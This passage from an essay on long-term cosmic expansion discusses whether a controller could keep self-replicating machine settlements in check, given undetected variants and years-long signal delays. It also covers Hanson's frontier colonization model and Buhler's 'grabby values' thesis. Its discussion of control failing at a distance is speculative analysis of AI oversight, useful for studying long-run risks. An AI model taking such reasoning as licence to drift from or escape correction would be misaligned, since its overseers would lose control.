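Ellen's argument is stronger over long periods. The inspection system's own parts can change too, and variants it can't detect will survive, as they did in Ofria's experiment with digital organisms. This is a good reason to doubt plans that need perfect control for millions of years. But we can't infer from it whether control would fail in a century or a billion years, and nobody has measured how fast such changes would accumulate. The prediction that people would die also requires evidence that the hardware which spreads best would need conditions that kill us.

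Researchers could start by simulating a network of factories under one controller. They could give parts of the network small inherited differences, some of which help those parts multiply, and test whether the helpful differences spread more often as the network grows.

### Years between messages

A controller on Earth can check a factory on the other side of the planet in a fraction of a second. The nearest star system is more than four light years away, so checking a factory there would take over eight years.

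Enforcement would be slower still. If a settlement 50 light years away broke an agreement, the news would take 50 years to arrive. A fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would then take 500 years to get there. By then, the settlement might have founded others.

If distant settlements of machines learn, redesign themselves or adapt to local materials, they could form separate lineages, much as isolated populations of animals become separate species. They will receive each other's improvements years late, and some may no longer fit. Distance alone isn't enough to separate them, since two settlements with identical AIs, accurate copying and the same fixed goals could remain alike without exchanging messages. Separate lineages would restore some of the variety that Hanson thinks human cultures have lost, though nobody could be sure of correcting a settlement that went badly wrong.

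### The race at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asks which settlers would dominate the edge of an expanding civilisation. In his model, "seeds" land near stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first gets the site, because nobody can enforce property rights ahead of the frontier. Colonists vary in what they want, and the expansion lasts long enough for selection to act.

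Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Let x be the distance they travel, and T the time from one landing to the next. The frontier then moves at:

the highest value of x / T for which N / A ≥ 1

If colonies at the frontier could more than replace themselves, some of their descendants could give up part of that growth to move faster. Those descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. So at a stable frontier, only one of each colony's seeds survives on average.

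Fitness at the frontier therefore depends on speed as well as numbers. Suppose patient colonists grow for 500 years before founding ten new colonies each, while hasty ones grow for 400 years before founding one. Each journey covers 5 light years and takes 50 years. After 100,000 years, the patient colonists have spread about 909 light years and the hasty ones about 1,111. There may be far more patient colonies overall, but every colony in the outer 200 light years is a hasty one.

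Frontier colonists would also devote a great deal of their resources to protecting their seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives, halving the danger per light year raises the survival rate to one in a million, and halving the danger again raises it to one in a thousand. Hanson concludes that colonies would put almost all the resources they could quickly use into launching seeds. Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation.

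Hanson compares fast colonization to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the large trunks. Resources that take a long time to exploit, such as most of a star's light, would remain, and slower settlers with other values might use them later. Colonists who wanted gardens could also launch their seeds first and plant the gardens afterwards, as long as the planting didn't slow the next launch. Selection for speed at the edge might therefore leave much of the interior to other values.

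Longer journeys could also weaken the selection. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short journeys, so selection has many generations to act on. Crossing 100,000 light years takes 20,000 generations in steps of 5 light years, but ten in steps of 10,000.

Coordination might prevent the race, but it would be hard to maintain. In a mailing-list message from March 1998, Hanson argued that the effort needed to catch colonists who slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. Wei Dai, another participant, suggested that if large regions coordinated internally, the pressure for speed might apply only at their borders. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said it would take a model to find out. In a 2008 paper, Hanson wrote that the mix of personalities at the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a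 crucial era.

Only the model supports the frontier result. Hanson showed that a wave of colonists could have passed our region and left it looking empty, but he acknowledged that the sky would look the same if no wave had ever started. The model also leaves out mutation, and he said in another message that it was unclear how much mutation there would be.

### Grabby values

In 2023 Jim Buhler proposed the more general "grabby values" thesis. He argued that some values encourage expansion more than others, and that we should expect those values to be more common among the civilisations and AIs that expand most.

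This could happen without direct competition. If 99 civilisations stay at home and one settles a million star systems, more than 99.9% of inhabited systems will have that one civilisation's values. The thesis is less specific about which values these are. A civilisation might expand because it loves power, or because it wants to fill the galaxy with happy people.

Selection within a civilisation requires more assumptions. Buhler imagines one group that wants to expand whatever the consequences and another that wants to expand only if it is safe. If the groups race separately, the reckless one should usually win. If the cautious people join the reckless group's project to make it safer, they may slow it down until they stop objecting or the reckless group pushes them out.

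One reader thought selection would be weak within civilisations and extremely weak between them. Strong selection within a civilisation needs many different groups competing for a long time. The people now seeking control of advanced AI seem only somewhat more power-hungry than average, and a government takeover of the AI projects might reverse that trend.

Buhler agreed that the effect would largely disappear if an AI's values became fixed early. If people could keep changing those values, he expected the pressure to grow once a race into space began. He conceded that no such race has properly started, and that most of the likely contestants are still competing over AI.
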